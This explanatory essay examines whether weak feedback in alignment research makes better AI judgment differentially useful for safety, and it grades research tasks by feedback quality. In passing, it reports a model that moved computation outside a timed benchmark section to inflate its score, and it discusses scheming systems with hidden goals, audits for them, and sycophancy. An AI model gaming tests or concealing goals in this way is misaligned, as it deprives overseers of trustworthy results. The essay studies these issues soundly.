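# The feedback-loop asymmetry between capabilities research and alignment research

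## The argument, step by step

The feedback-loop asymmetry is a claimed difference between research that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable and research that makes them safe. Capabilities researchers can usually run an experiment and see fairly soon whether an idea worked. Safety researchers often get a slow or ambiguous answer, or none, so they rely more on their own judgment. Some people in AI safety conclude from this that if AI systems had better judgment, safety work would benefit more than capabilities work, and so improving that judgment is a good use of effort. The argument from the difference to this conclusion has several steps, and any of them can fail.

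### Terms, with an example from each field

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. For example, a team that wants a language model to write better code might change the mix of training data, train the model and run it on a benchmark, here a fixed set of programming problems that a computer can mark. If the score is higher than the previous one, the team keeps the change. This cycle of trying something, observing the result and adjusting is a feedback loop. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes capabilities research in general as a repeated cycle of training, measuring against a benchmark and updating the training.

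Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on knowing whether they do. Suppose another team wants to know whether the coding model is honest. The team can ask it a few thousand questions and count the false answers. The count is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how the model will behave after release, in situations the questions didn't cover and where it may be able to do serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced model in such a situation to see what it does. The team therefore has no ground truth, meaning no accepted correct answer or observed outcome to check its reading of the count against, so someone has to judge how much the count shows.

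That decision calls for judgment, which is the ability to tell good ideas, arguments and plans from bad ones before a decisive test or without one. Research taste is judgment about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. The coding team also needed taste to choose which data mix to try, but it could tell from the benchmark score if it had chosen badly.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They worry most about fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, because even a careful reviewer will approve wrong answers. Interpreting the honesty count may well be such a task.

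### The six premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Capabilities researchers can test their results quickly and clearly.
2. Alignment researchers, for much of their work, cannot.
3. Where tests are weak, the quality of research depends on judgment.
4. A given gain in the judgment of AI systems therefore adds more to alignment research than to capabilities research.
5. Developers can get that gain without an equal gain in capabilities.
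6. People can trust the systems that would use the judgment.

The conclusion is that improving AI judgment is a differential improvement: it helps safety work more than it speeds up dangerous capabilities.

The list is a reconstruction from several writers. Bowkis and colleagues state premises 1 and 2 outright. Much of the rest appears in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny. It concerns handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do safety research and make strategic decisions with most of the work unchecked. Greenblatt and Stastny write that such systems need "good epistemics even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops", where epistemics means the habits by which one arrives at true beliefs. They want AI systems to become able to do all of the safety work sooner relative to more dangerous milestones,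 though they allow that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. For most of the essay they assume that someone has separately dealt with scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so premise 6 is largely an assumption for them.

Premises 3 and 4 link weak tests to the value of judgment. A researcher with a reliable test that is easy to run can try twenty ideas and use the test to find the one that works, so better judgment saves her some of the nineteen failures. Without such a test, she has to choose among the twenty herself, and if she chooses wrongly she may never find out, so better judgment changes which answer she ends up believing.

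### Understanding and building

The argument predates the current interest in automated safety research. Ought, an organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, published a version in *The spectrum* (2022). It contrasted long-horizon tasks, for which gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", with short-horizon tasks on which AI systems can learn from plentiful data. The long-horizon tasks included multi-year forecasting, AI policy, institutional planning and alignment research. The short-horizon tasks included keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations and developing new toxic molecules. Ought feared that AI would by default get good at the short-horizon tasks first, and called the attempt to correct this "differential capabilities".

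Lukas Finnveden gave the idea a more careful form in an essay on AI and society's ways of finding things out, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He separates how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world from how useful it is for building new technologies. His central examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. For building they are coding, AI research and development, biological research and development, and making robots. He lists four differences:

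- Building typically has better empirical feedback loops.
- Accurate and precise mathematical models are typically easier to make in building, and more helpful there.
- Building is typically more specialised and modular, while understanding relies more on combining a lot of messy data from different disciplines.
- Building is typically less political, while people who try to understand the world more often have to correct for political bias.

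Finnveden thinks the feedback loops and the mathematics are the most important differences because they determine how researchers can work. With good feedback, researchers can try plausible ideas until one works, or train an opaque neural network to solve the problem. If the problem reduces to mathematics, they can check a theory soon after someone proposes it. Without either, they depend on imprecise reasoning and on intuitions formed from few cases, which have to be good enough both to suggest a result and to justify trusting it.

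This is also why he thinks someone could advance understanding separately from building. If the two kinds of work call for different methods of reasoning, improving the methods that matter for understanding should do less for building. One route he names is scalable oversight, research on helping people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, along with closely related research. He expects it to help disproportionately where feedback is poor. Another route is direct practice on tasks such as forecasting and strategic analysis.

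Finnveden claims less than later users of the argument sometimes do. He says he suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for AI to be better at understanding relative to building, because new technologies could cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands and better understanding could lower that risk. He grants exceptions to all four differences and says only that they "may lead to some opportunities" to advance one side over the other.

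His distinction also doesn't fit alignment research neatly. AI research and development is one of his clear examples of building, but alignment research isn't a central example of either category. Much of it consists of writing code and running experiments, which looks like building. Deciding what the experiments imply about a future system looks like forecasting or philosophy. His distinction therefore supports the six-premise argument when applied to the interpretive part of alignment research, but gives it much less support for the rest. Ought, by contrast, had put the whole field on one side.

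Abram Demski prefers to separate short-term from long-term impacts, rather than capabilities from alignment. In the discussion below his post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), which is about AI output that looks right and is wrong ("slop"), he deliberately avoids saying that capabilities are easier to train than alignment because of better feedback. A developer can quickly test what a proposed change to an AI system does now, but what it does several rounds of development later is much harder to check. This distinction applies within both fields, since capabilities research has consequences nobody can test in time and some alignment research gets its answer the same day. Demski's distinction seems more accurate, but it makes the argument harder to apply, because knowing that a project is alignment research no longer settles whether premise 2 holds for it.

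### A true asymmetry and a false conclusion

Premises 1 and 2 are the asymmetry. Grant them completely, and the conclusion can still be false.

In a hypothetical case, a new training method improves a model's judgment. Over a year, the model's better advice saves an alignment team 30 days that it would have spent on bad ideas. It saves a capabilities team only 10, because that team would have caught most of its bad ideas with the benchmark anyway. So far premises 1 to 4 all hold. But the method also makes the model a better programmer and planner, which saves the capabilities team another 25 days and the alignment team another 3. The totals are 35 days for capabilities and 33 for alignment, so the improvement helps capabilities more than alignment. If the extra saving for capabilities had been 10 days instead of 25, the totals would have been 20 and 33, and the conclusion would have held.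 We can't tell from the asymmetry which of these numbers to expect.

Charlie Griffin starts from much the same point but goes further and reaches a different conclusion. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, he grants that research ideas are hard to judge directly in capabilities too, but there their quality eventually shows up in benchmark results. Alignment may have no feedback that is both safe and direct. He compares this to drug testing, where giving a patient the drug is informative but kills the patient if it fails, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in a body. Griffin infers that automated alignment research could fall behind automated capabilities research, and could fail even if the alignment problem has a solution. The asymmetry can therefore make good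 judgment scarce in alignment as well as valuable.

The main objections strike at different premises.

**Premise 2 is that much alignment work lacks clear tests.** Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and he compares much of the field to ordinary science in biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) targets ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so an attempted remedy gets a score. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that its measures are only proxies for misbehaviour after release. These points narrow the argument without refuting it. As more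 alignment research gets usable scores, judgment has a special role in a smaller part of it.

**Premise 3 is that quality then depends on judgment.** Researchers can respond to a weak test by building a better one. Griffin treats the search for alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback as the crux. If researchers find enough of these tasks, they need to rely less on judgment.

**Premise 4 is that alignment gains more.** *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) partly grants the asymmetry, accepting that alignment seems to need more conceptual breakthroughs. But it argues that many of the same weaknesses hold back both fields, such as poor epistemics, trouble with messy conceptual reasoning, and unreliability on tasks without ground truth. If a capabilities team's worst mistakes are also mistakes of judgment, better judgment may help it as much as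 it helps an alignment team.

**Premise 5, that the gain comes without an equal gain in capabilities.** This premise contains two claims, and objectors have attacked both. The first is that developers can produce the gain at all. Bowkis and colleagues hold that training on human approval is not enough for the hardest fuzzy tasks, since approval does not show that the work is correct, and they see minimal progress so far on reliable alternatives. The lack of feedback in alignment makes judgment valuable, but it also removes the obvious way to train it. Premise 2 therefore counts against premise 5, and a defender of the argument needs to do more than insist that alignment has terrible feedback.

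The other claim is that spillover, the part of the improvement that also speeds up capabilities research, stays small. Under Demski's post, one participant imagined bringing the abilities useful for safety forward by three days while bringing dangerous ones forward by one. Steven Byrnes replied that he thinks the ratio is one to one. In his view, the main thing current AI lacks that a dangerous superintelligence would have is the ability to form coherent and correct understandings of complex domains, which is nearly what "better judgment" means. Carlsmith adds that a special effort may not be needed, because ordinary science requires conceptual thinking and so there will be market pressure to make AI good at it. But this also weakens premise 5, since an ability that companies will pay for is unlikely to benefit safety work alone.

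**Premise 6, that people can trust the systems.** *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* treats trust as a tighter bottleneck than research skill, noting that developers still cannot reliably prevent sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), let alone worse faults. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai hopes that strategically competent AI systems might recognise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. He adds that the effort could backfire if those systems are not aligned, because they would then use their better strategy to pursue other goals.

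One further objection is compatible with all six premises. In the favourable version of the invented case, alignment gained 33 days, but capabilities still moved 20 days closer. The post on differential acceleration points out that campaigning for a pause, or developing technology to verify how much computing power others are using, takes calendar time. Someone relying on such plans could accept that better AI judgment is a differential improvement and still oppose working on it because it would leave less time for those plans.

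### Which premise to check first

To apply the argument to a given project, one can first check whether premise 2 holds for the task the project would help with. If that task has a trustworthy score, the argument gives no special reason to invest in judgment, and one can stop. Otherwise, the next step is to check whether premise 1 holds for the capabilities work that the same improvement would reach, since some of that work may also be slow and expensive to test. Premises 3 and 4 come next and are best considered together, by asking how much a better choice is worth when the test is weak and whether a better test would be cheaper to get.

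For premise 5, we need to know whether the training improves judgment on untested questions before we estimate spillover. A method that works only on questions with known answers may help capabilities research and do nothing for the alignment work it was meant for, in which case the ratio can't be favourable.

Premise 6 comes last because whether it holds depends on which systems will use the judgment and how much people will let them decide. It is also the most harmful premise to get wrong, because the mistake would make an untrustworthy system better at planning, whereas a mistake about premise 3 would probably waste effort. If a project satisfies the other five premises but leaves trust unsettled, there is at most a case for uses in which people can still catch and reverse the system's mistakes.

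## How to grade the feedback a research task gives

Checking premises 1 and 2 for a project means judging how good the feedback on a particular task is. Feedback can be bad in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. If a test is slow, researchers have to wait for the result. If it is noisy, they have to repeat it, and if it measures the wrong thing, they need a different test.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

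Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* roughly divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

He calls the simplest kind "number go up", where researchers check whether a precise measure improved. His main example is a language model's loss on internet text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Capabilities research has many such measures, and alignment research has some. For example, an alignment team can try to reduce how often a model cheats to get a high score (reward hacking), or raise its score on an honesty test.

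He calls work like most biology and physics "normal science". Researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but he thinks scientists have a fairly strong record of answering them, because they can keep testing ideas against experiments and check mathematics by formal methods. Fields that can do less of either have a harder time. For instance, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

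Carlsmith classes parts of capabilities research as normal science, because its researchers also have to interpret data and choose between experiments, though he notes that he isn't a capabilities researcher himself. He classes a lot of alignment research the same way, including the finding that training a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its reward hacking without removing it. He thinks alignment researchers are in one respect better placed than biologists, because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. Their experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, though that could change if they had to rerun the long first stage of training in many different ways.

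Conceptual research is research where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't find out in time who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. He also includes some alignment research, such as work on threat models, attempts to formalise what an agent is, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

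Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on the evidence available when someone has to evaluate it, not on how abstract the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. A question can also stop being conceptual. Researchers could once only argue about whether models would deceive their trainers, but they can now run experiments on parts of that question.

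He finds the other two kinds of research in both fields, but takes his examples of conceptual research only from alignment. By his definition, capabilities research probably includes some conceptual research too. A company that bets on an untried route to general AI, years before it can test the idea at full scale, has to rely on argument to choose that route. But it will eventually find out whether it was right, and if it was wrong it can try something else.

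A commenter on the essay called the three kinds a distraction, arguing that all that matters is how hard it is to verify progress. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but replied that we still need to know what makes progress easy or hard to verify. His three kinds explain only part of this. They don't cover, for example, how much a test costs or whether it is safe to run.

### Six properties

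The grader first writes down the decision that the result should inform and the test that the team would actually run before deciding. The same test can deserve different grades for different decisions. For example, a benchmark score may be enough to choose between two small models but of little help in deciding whether to release either of them. The grader then grades the test on six properties.

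| Property | Question | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | How soon does the result arrive? | Soon enough to change course many times | Soon enough to change course a few times | After the decision, or never |
| Cost | How many tests can the team afford? | Dozens | A handful | One or two |
| Noise | Would a repeat give the same result? | Nearly always | After averaging several repeats | Chance or disagreement swamps the difference |
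| Validity | Does the result track what matters? | Yes, judging by past outcomes | Probably, under conditions like those of the test | Nobody can tell |
| Safety | What is the worst that running the test could do? | Waste time and money | Do limited harm to others | Do permanent, large-scale harm |
| Recovery | If the team acts on a wrong result, can it notice and undo the mistake? | Yes, cheaply | Yes, after a real loss | No |

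How much a delay matters depends on the deadline. A team with 90 days before a decision and a test that takes three days can run it 30 times in sequence, unless its budget covers only ten tests. In alignment, progress in capabilities often sets the deadline. Griffin notes that what matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach it.

Noise is the easiest property to put a number on. Suppose two coding models each solve about 80 percent of the problems on a benchmark of 500. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it, is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points. A two-point gain could therefore easily be luck. The team would need about 3,200 problems before a two-point gain amounted to two standard errors. (This treats the two scores as independent. Comparing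 the models problem by problem usually takes fewer.)

Repeating an experiment doesn't fix poor validity. Another commenter under Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology. The commenter looked up how long certain signalling chemicals in the brain take to be reabsorbed after release, and found one figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating both experiments would probably reproduce both figures. One experiment had probably measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells, on the mistaken assumption that this is the same as reabsorption. Someone had to think of this explanation before further experiments could help.

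Human approval, which is often the only test available, can fail in the same way. On the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, reviewers make systematic mistakes, so using ten reviewers instead of two reduces the noise but not the errors they share.

The validity of feedback can also depend on whether the result is good or bad. If an AI reviewer points out a missing step in an argument, a person can usually confirm that it is missing, but they have no comparable way to confirm a report that nothing is missing. Many safety questions have this form, since the answer people hope for is that there is no problem.

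Safety, meaning the harm from running a test, is easy to confuse with recovery, which concerns what happens after people believe the result. An honesty test on a model that is cut off from the outside world is safe to run, but acting on a falsely reassuring score could be disastrous. In Carlsmith's comparison of the two fields, when an AI system cheats or flatters its way through capabilities work, a training run fails and the team tries again, but when it does so in a safety case meant to prevent catastrophe, the team may not get another try, or the mistake may already have done great harm.

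I would read validity first and recovery second rather than average the six grades, because a good grade for speed doesn't make up for a poor one for validity. A fast, cheap and precise test of the wrong thing helps a team get better at the wrong thing. Recovery comes next because a team that can notice and undo its mistakes can work with a test of only fair validity, since later results will correct it, but a team that can't needs the test to be right the first time. Delay, cost and noise then show how quickly the team can learn, and more money or time will often improve them.

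### Direct tests and safe tests

More valid tests are often less safe. Griffin illustrates this trade-off between direct and safe feedback with drug testing. The more fully a test puts an idea into effect, the more we can learn from it and the more harm it can do. A task therefore has a range of possible tests, and the question is whether any of them is both valid enough and safe enough.

Suppose a company wants an AI system that makes its staff more productive. It can try the system on practice tasks, then with one department, and finally deploy it everywhere and look at profits. The financial and legal risks grow along the way, but Griffin thinks they may grow smoothly, and even an irresponsible company could learn something by deploying first and checking the results afterwards. Vague tasks can get feedback this way too. For example, nobody can score a document about company culture directly,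 but the company can look for its effect on profit.

Nobody can run the equivalent test on a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system that is far more capable than people and pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The developers would have to deploy it and observe the catastrophe before correcting it, and by then they might be unable to. Safe substitutes, such as human evaluators' approval, may reward work that only looks right.

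Griffin claims only that collecting the feedback isn't the dangerous part, not that making AI more capable is safe. This is true of most capabilities tests, but less so as systems gain more power to act. A capable agent given tools and internet access can do damage outside the test, even when the researchers only want to measure its performance.

He treats sparse feedback as a separate problem, one that seems to him to affect the two fields more equally. Feedback is sparse when results are rare compared with the number of decisions behind them. A capabilities team may make a hundred choices before a large training run turns out badly, and the team can't tell from the result which choice was wrong. Alignment teams have the same difficulty with long experiments. The slowness of alignment experiments is therefore weak support for the asymmetry. A task for which every valid test is unsafe would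 be stronger support.

### The outermost loop

Besides the tests researchers use day to day, a field has an outermost feedback loop, the final test of whether its work succeeded. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that for capabilities this test rests on fairly objective measures, such as revenue from AI and later perhaps the world's production of chips and electricity, while people can evaluate alignment only by their own fallible judgment. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, and if so, no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought this very possible.

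Revenue is a poor guide to any single research choice, since it arrives late and also depends on prices and marketing. But it limits how long a company can misjudge what makes AI useful, because customers will eventually leave for a competitor that judged better.

The claim that alignment has no outer loop seems too strong for current systems. When an agent deletes files it should have left alone, its users notice and complain, so alignment has an outer loop for faults that people can see and survive. It has none for faults that a system successfully hides, or that first appear once the system is powerful enough to make them permanent.

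### Six tasks graded

The following grades are rough judgments rather than measurements, and a specialist might move several of them by a step. Three of the tasks come from capabilities research:

- changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training
- choosing the data mixture for a frontier run, which is a training run at the largest scale a company can manage
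- replacing the architecture, the basic design of the network

The other three come from alignment and safety work:

- building a jailbreak classifier, a filter that catches attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help
- auditing a model for hidden goals before release
- arguing that a training method will still work on far more capable systems

| Task | Test | Delay | Cost | Noise | Validity | Safety | Recovery |
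|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer change | Train small models with each optimizer | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Data mixture for a frontier run | Train smaller models on each mixture | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| New architecture | Train both designs at several sizes | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Jailbreak classifier | Try new attacks and harmless requests | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
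| Audit for hidden goals | Have several teams investigate the model | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor if the model is powerful |
| Argument about far more capable systems | Ask experts to criticise it | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |

The jailbreak classifier gets nearly the same grades as the optimizer change. Its builders can measure how many attacks it misses and how many harmless requests it blocks, then retrain it the same day. It gets only a fair grade for validity because attackers will invent methods the test didn't include, and only a fair grade for recovery because nobody can take back harmful instructions a model has already given. Still, premise 2 mostly fails for this task, and the builders would probably gain more from a larger set of attacks than from a wiser adviser.

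The new architecture gets worse grades than the classifier for delay, cost and noise. A fair comparison needs large runs and careful tuning of both designs, and an advantage in small models may disappear in large ones. Recovery is good if the team adopts a bad design, because it can go back to the old one, but a team that rejects a good design may never discover its mistake. Premise 1 is therefore weaker here than for the optimizer, and better judgment could save a capabilities team a lot of money.

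The main difficulty with the audit is interpreting a clean result. Suppose the investigators start with a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that their audit never raises a false alarm. The audit found the hidden goal in 80 percent of trials on models where colleagues had planted one. If it does equally well on goals that arise by accident, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If it finds only 20 percent of accidental goals, the chance falls to about 8 percent. To measure the detection rate for accidental goals, the investigators would need a collection of models that they already know to have them.

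Building a far more capable system with the method and observing it would test the argument about such systems more directly than expert criticism does. This would raise the validity grade from poor to fair or good, at least for faults the system didn't hide, but lower the safety grade from good to poor. This is Griffin's trade-off within a single task. Experiments on weaker models fall somewhere in between, and they help only to the extent that the weaker models resemble the later ones.

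### Adding up across the fields

Comparing whole fields means combining many such grades, and the total depends on how they are weighted. One forecaster spent about a week on such a comparison, trying to predict the order in which AI would speed up ten areas of research tenfold. Five were safety areas, including alignment theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The other five were capabilities areas, including training efficiency and agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks).

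The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and combined these scores with estimates from three AI models. Higher scores mean that AI could speed up the area more easily. The field averages below are based on the published scores.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
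| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted result | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04, but the scores for capabilities and safety areas overlapped. Improving the algorithms for the first stage of training scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because progress there depends heavily on computing power.

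Replying to a comment, the forecaster said that feedback signals favoured capabilities more than any other factor, and that removing the scheming factor would not change the conclusion. Without the feedback factor, capabilities' lead in the scores shrinks from 1.24 points to about 0.08, because the safety areas' lower dependence on computing power offsets nearly everything else. The forecast therefore depends on the asymmetry, and it isn't independent evidence for it because the feedback scores are estimates by one person and three AI models.

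Some of those scores may be right today but too high by the time AI does much of the research. Replying to the forecaster, the same commenter pointed out that once AI systems can handle most week-long tasks, testing them on harder ones will take longer than it does now, and capabilities researchers will have to wait or find a faster proxy. The commenter made exceptions for work on efficiency, where researchers hold the system's abilities constant, and for the first stage of training, where success at predicting text already serves as a good proxy.

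## Feedback in capabilities research, and where it is slow or misleading

Premise 1, that capabilities researchers can test their results quickly and clearly, holds best for work on making existing code run faster. The researcher changes the code, runs it, checks that the output is still correct, and sees how long it took.

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a task of this kind that Anthropic gives every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

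Anthropic designed this test, ran it on its own models and reported the figures itself. It warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a factor of 52 does not mean that real training runs would finish 52 times sooner. The comparison between models is more informative. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists scores of 16.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task.

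Even a timed test can give a false result. In one, Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that the program called outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic's checks flagged this, the company excluded the affected attempts, and people reviewed every run with a top score. The false result was easy to catch because a reviewer could see in the code what the model had done.

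### Automated trial and error

Several groups have built systems that run this loop without people choosing the experiments. In one, described in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents improve training recipes, the code and settings that determine how a model learns. An agent reads the record of earlier trials, proposes a change, edits the code and submits it. A separate program that the agent can't edit measures the result and adds it to the record, including any crash. Each agent specialises in an area such as architecture or data, but they all share the record. People did not choose proposals or repair failed trials once the search had started.

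The agents worked on three tasks:

| Task | Trials | Improvements kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict web text with a model of at most 16 megabytes, after ten minutes of training on eight fast chips | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 (0.81% lower, which is better) |
| Raise a small language model's benchmark score within a fixed training budget | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 (38.7% higher) |
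| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible | 97 | 4 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds (4.59% less) |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 produced an improvement that the system kept. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. The agents failed about 26 times for every success, but they could still make progress because each failure took minutes and they could identify it from the measurement.

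On the text-prediction task, Ning and colleagues also tested how much the record of past results helped. In 200 trials, agents with access to it found 16 improvements and lowered the error measure by 0.73 percent. Agents without it found 3 and lowered the measure by 0.33 percent. They ran each condition only once, so the exact ratio could be partly luck, but the difference is about what one would expect if learning from results mattered more than having many ideas.

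Ten agents working in parallel completed about 18 trials an hour, so 200 trials took around 11 hours. Ning and colleagues say this kind of research is possible only when results come back soon enough to shape later proposals. They also say the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

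Another system got larger gains in fewer rounds. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed ideas, and a program implemented and tested them in parallel. The researchers first used evolutionary search, which repeatedly builds on the ideas that scored best. Within ten rounds, it raised the score on a post-training task from 48.0 to 69.4 percent (post-training is the later stage, which refines a model's behaviour). It also cut the time for a pre-training task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

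The researchers then used the same results to train the model that proposed the ideas. The quick, clear test had been enough to pick out good ideas, but training on its results improved only the model's average idea. Its best ideas got no better because the model settled on simple ones.

Not all capabilities research is like these tasks. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. The testers cautioned that the problem might be especially suited to automation. According to the system card, it had "a clear verification signal with relatively fast feedback loops", unlike many AI research tasks.

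### What small experiments miss

All of these experiments used small models. Companies want to know what will work in a frontier run, but they can rarely test this directly. If a company sets aside as much computing power for experiments as for its final training run, it can run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the final scale, ten at a tenth, or one at full scale.

Fast feedback on code can speed up the field only so much. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the speed of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. One reason it gave is that promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes computing power however quickly someone writes the code.

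Even automated systems are limited by how many experiments they can run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to propose better changes to other language models. The researchers trained it on a second model's predictions of how much each proposal would help, rather than running every proposal, which would have been the most direct test. From time to time they ran some of the highly rated proposals and gave the second model the results to keep its predictions accurate. This method gives researchers far more feedback, but most of it consists of predicted results.

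Small experiments are still useful when their results carry over to larger models, as they sometimes do. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on a small language model for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, all 20 carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This was not a controlled study, according to the same article, and doubling the number of layers is a small increase in scale compared with going from a hobby project to a frontier training run.

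Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the longer step. They define the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs a computing budget of C/f(C) to match the old one's performance with a budget of C. If f(C) is 2, the new algorithm needs half the computing power. An experiment on a small model correctly measures the gain for a large one if f(C) is the same at every scale, but underestimates it if f(C) grows with C.

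Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. Testing the changes separately had therefore overstated their combined effect.

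They then compared designs at several sizes. A modern Transformer and an early-style one improved with scale at almost the same rate, so a small test would have been a fairly good guide to the later refinements. But a modern Transformer pulled further ahead of the LSTM, the older design it replaced, as the target got harder. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divided computing power between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Because the factors multiply, their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360),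 or 88 percent, of the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that transformative improvements may be hard to identify early, and that some algorithms might even look worse at small scale but better at large scale. Their two cases support this to different degrees. The Transformer was already well ahead in their small experiments, so a team that ran such a test would have chosen correctly and only underestimated the gain.

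The choice of how to divide computing power between model size and training data is a better example of small experiments giving misleading results. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for how much to increase each as the computing budget grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use more data than that rule recommended. Later work traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments. The two rules give similar results at the scales tested in 2020 and diverge at larger ones, so more experiments of the same size would have kept supporting the wrong rule.

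The 88 percent figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the measured trend for LSTMs. They ran no experiments on training data or on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and they don't know how many developers followed the 2020 rule. The finding that most refinements behave the same at every scale tested is more certain than the size of the two large gains.

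Poorly chosen settings can also mislead researchers. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimizer, was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers. A later study found that the difference almost disappears with the right settings. Earlier comparisons had used well-tuned Adam and badly tuned stochastic gradient descent, so repeating them produced the same clear but misleading result.

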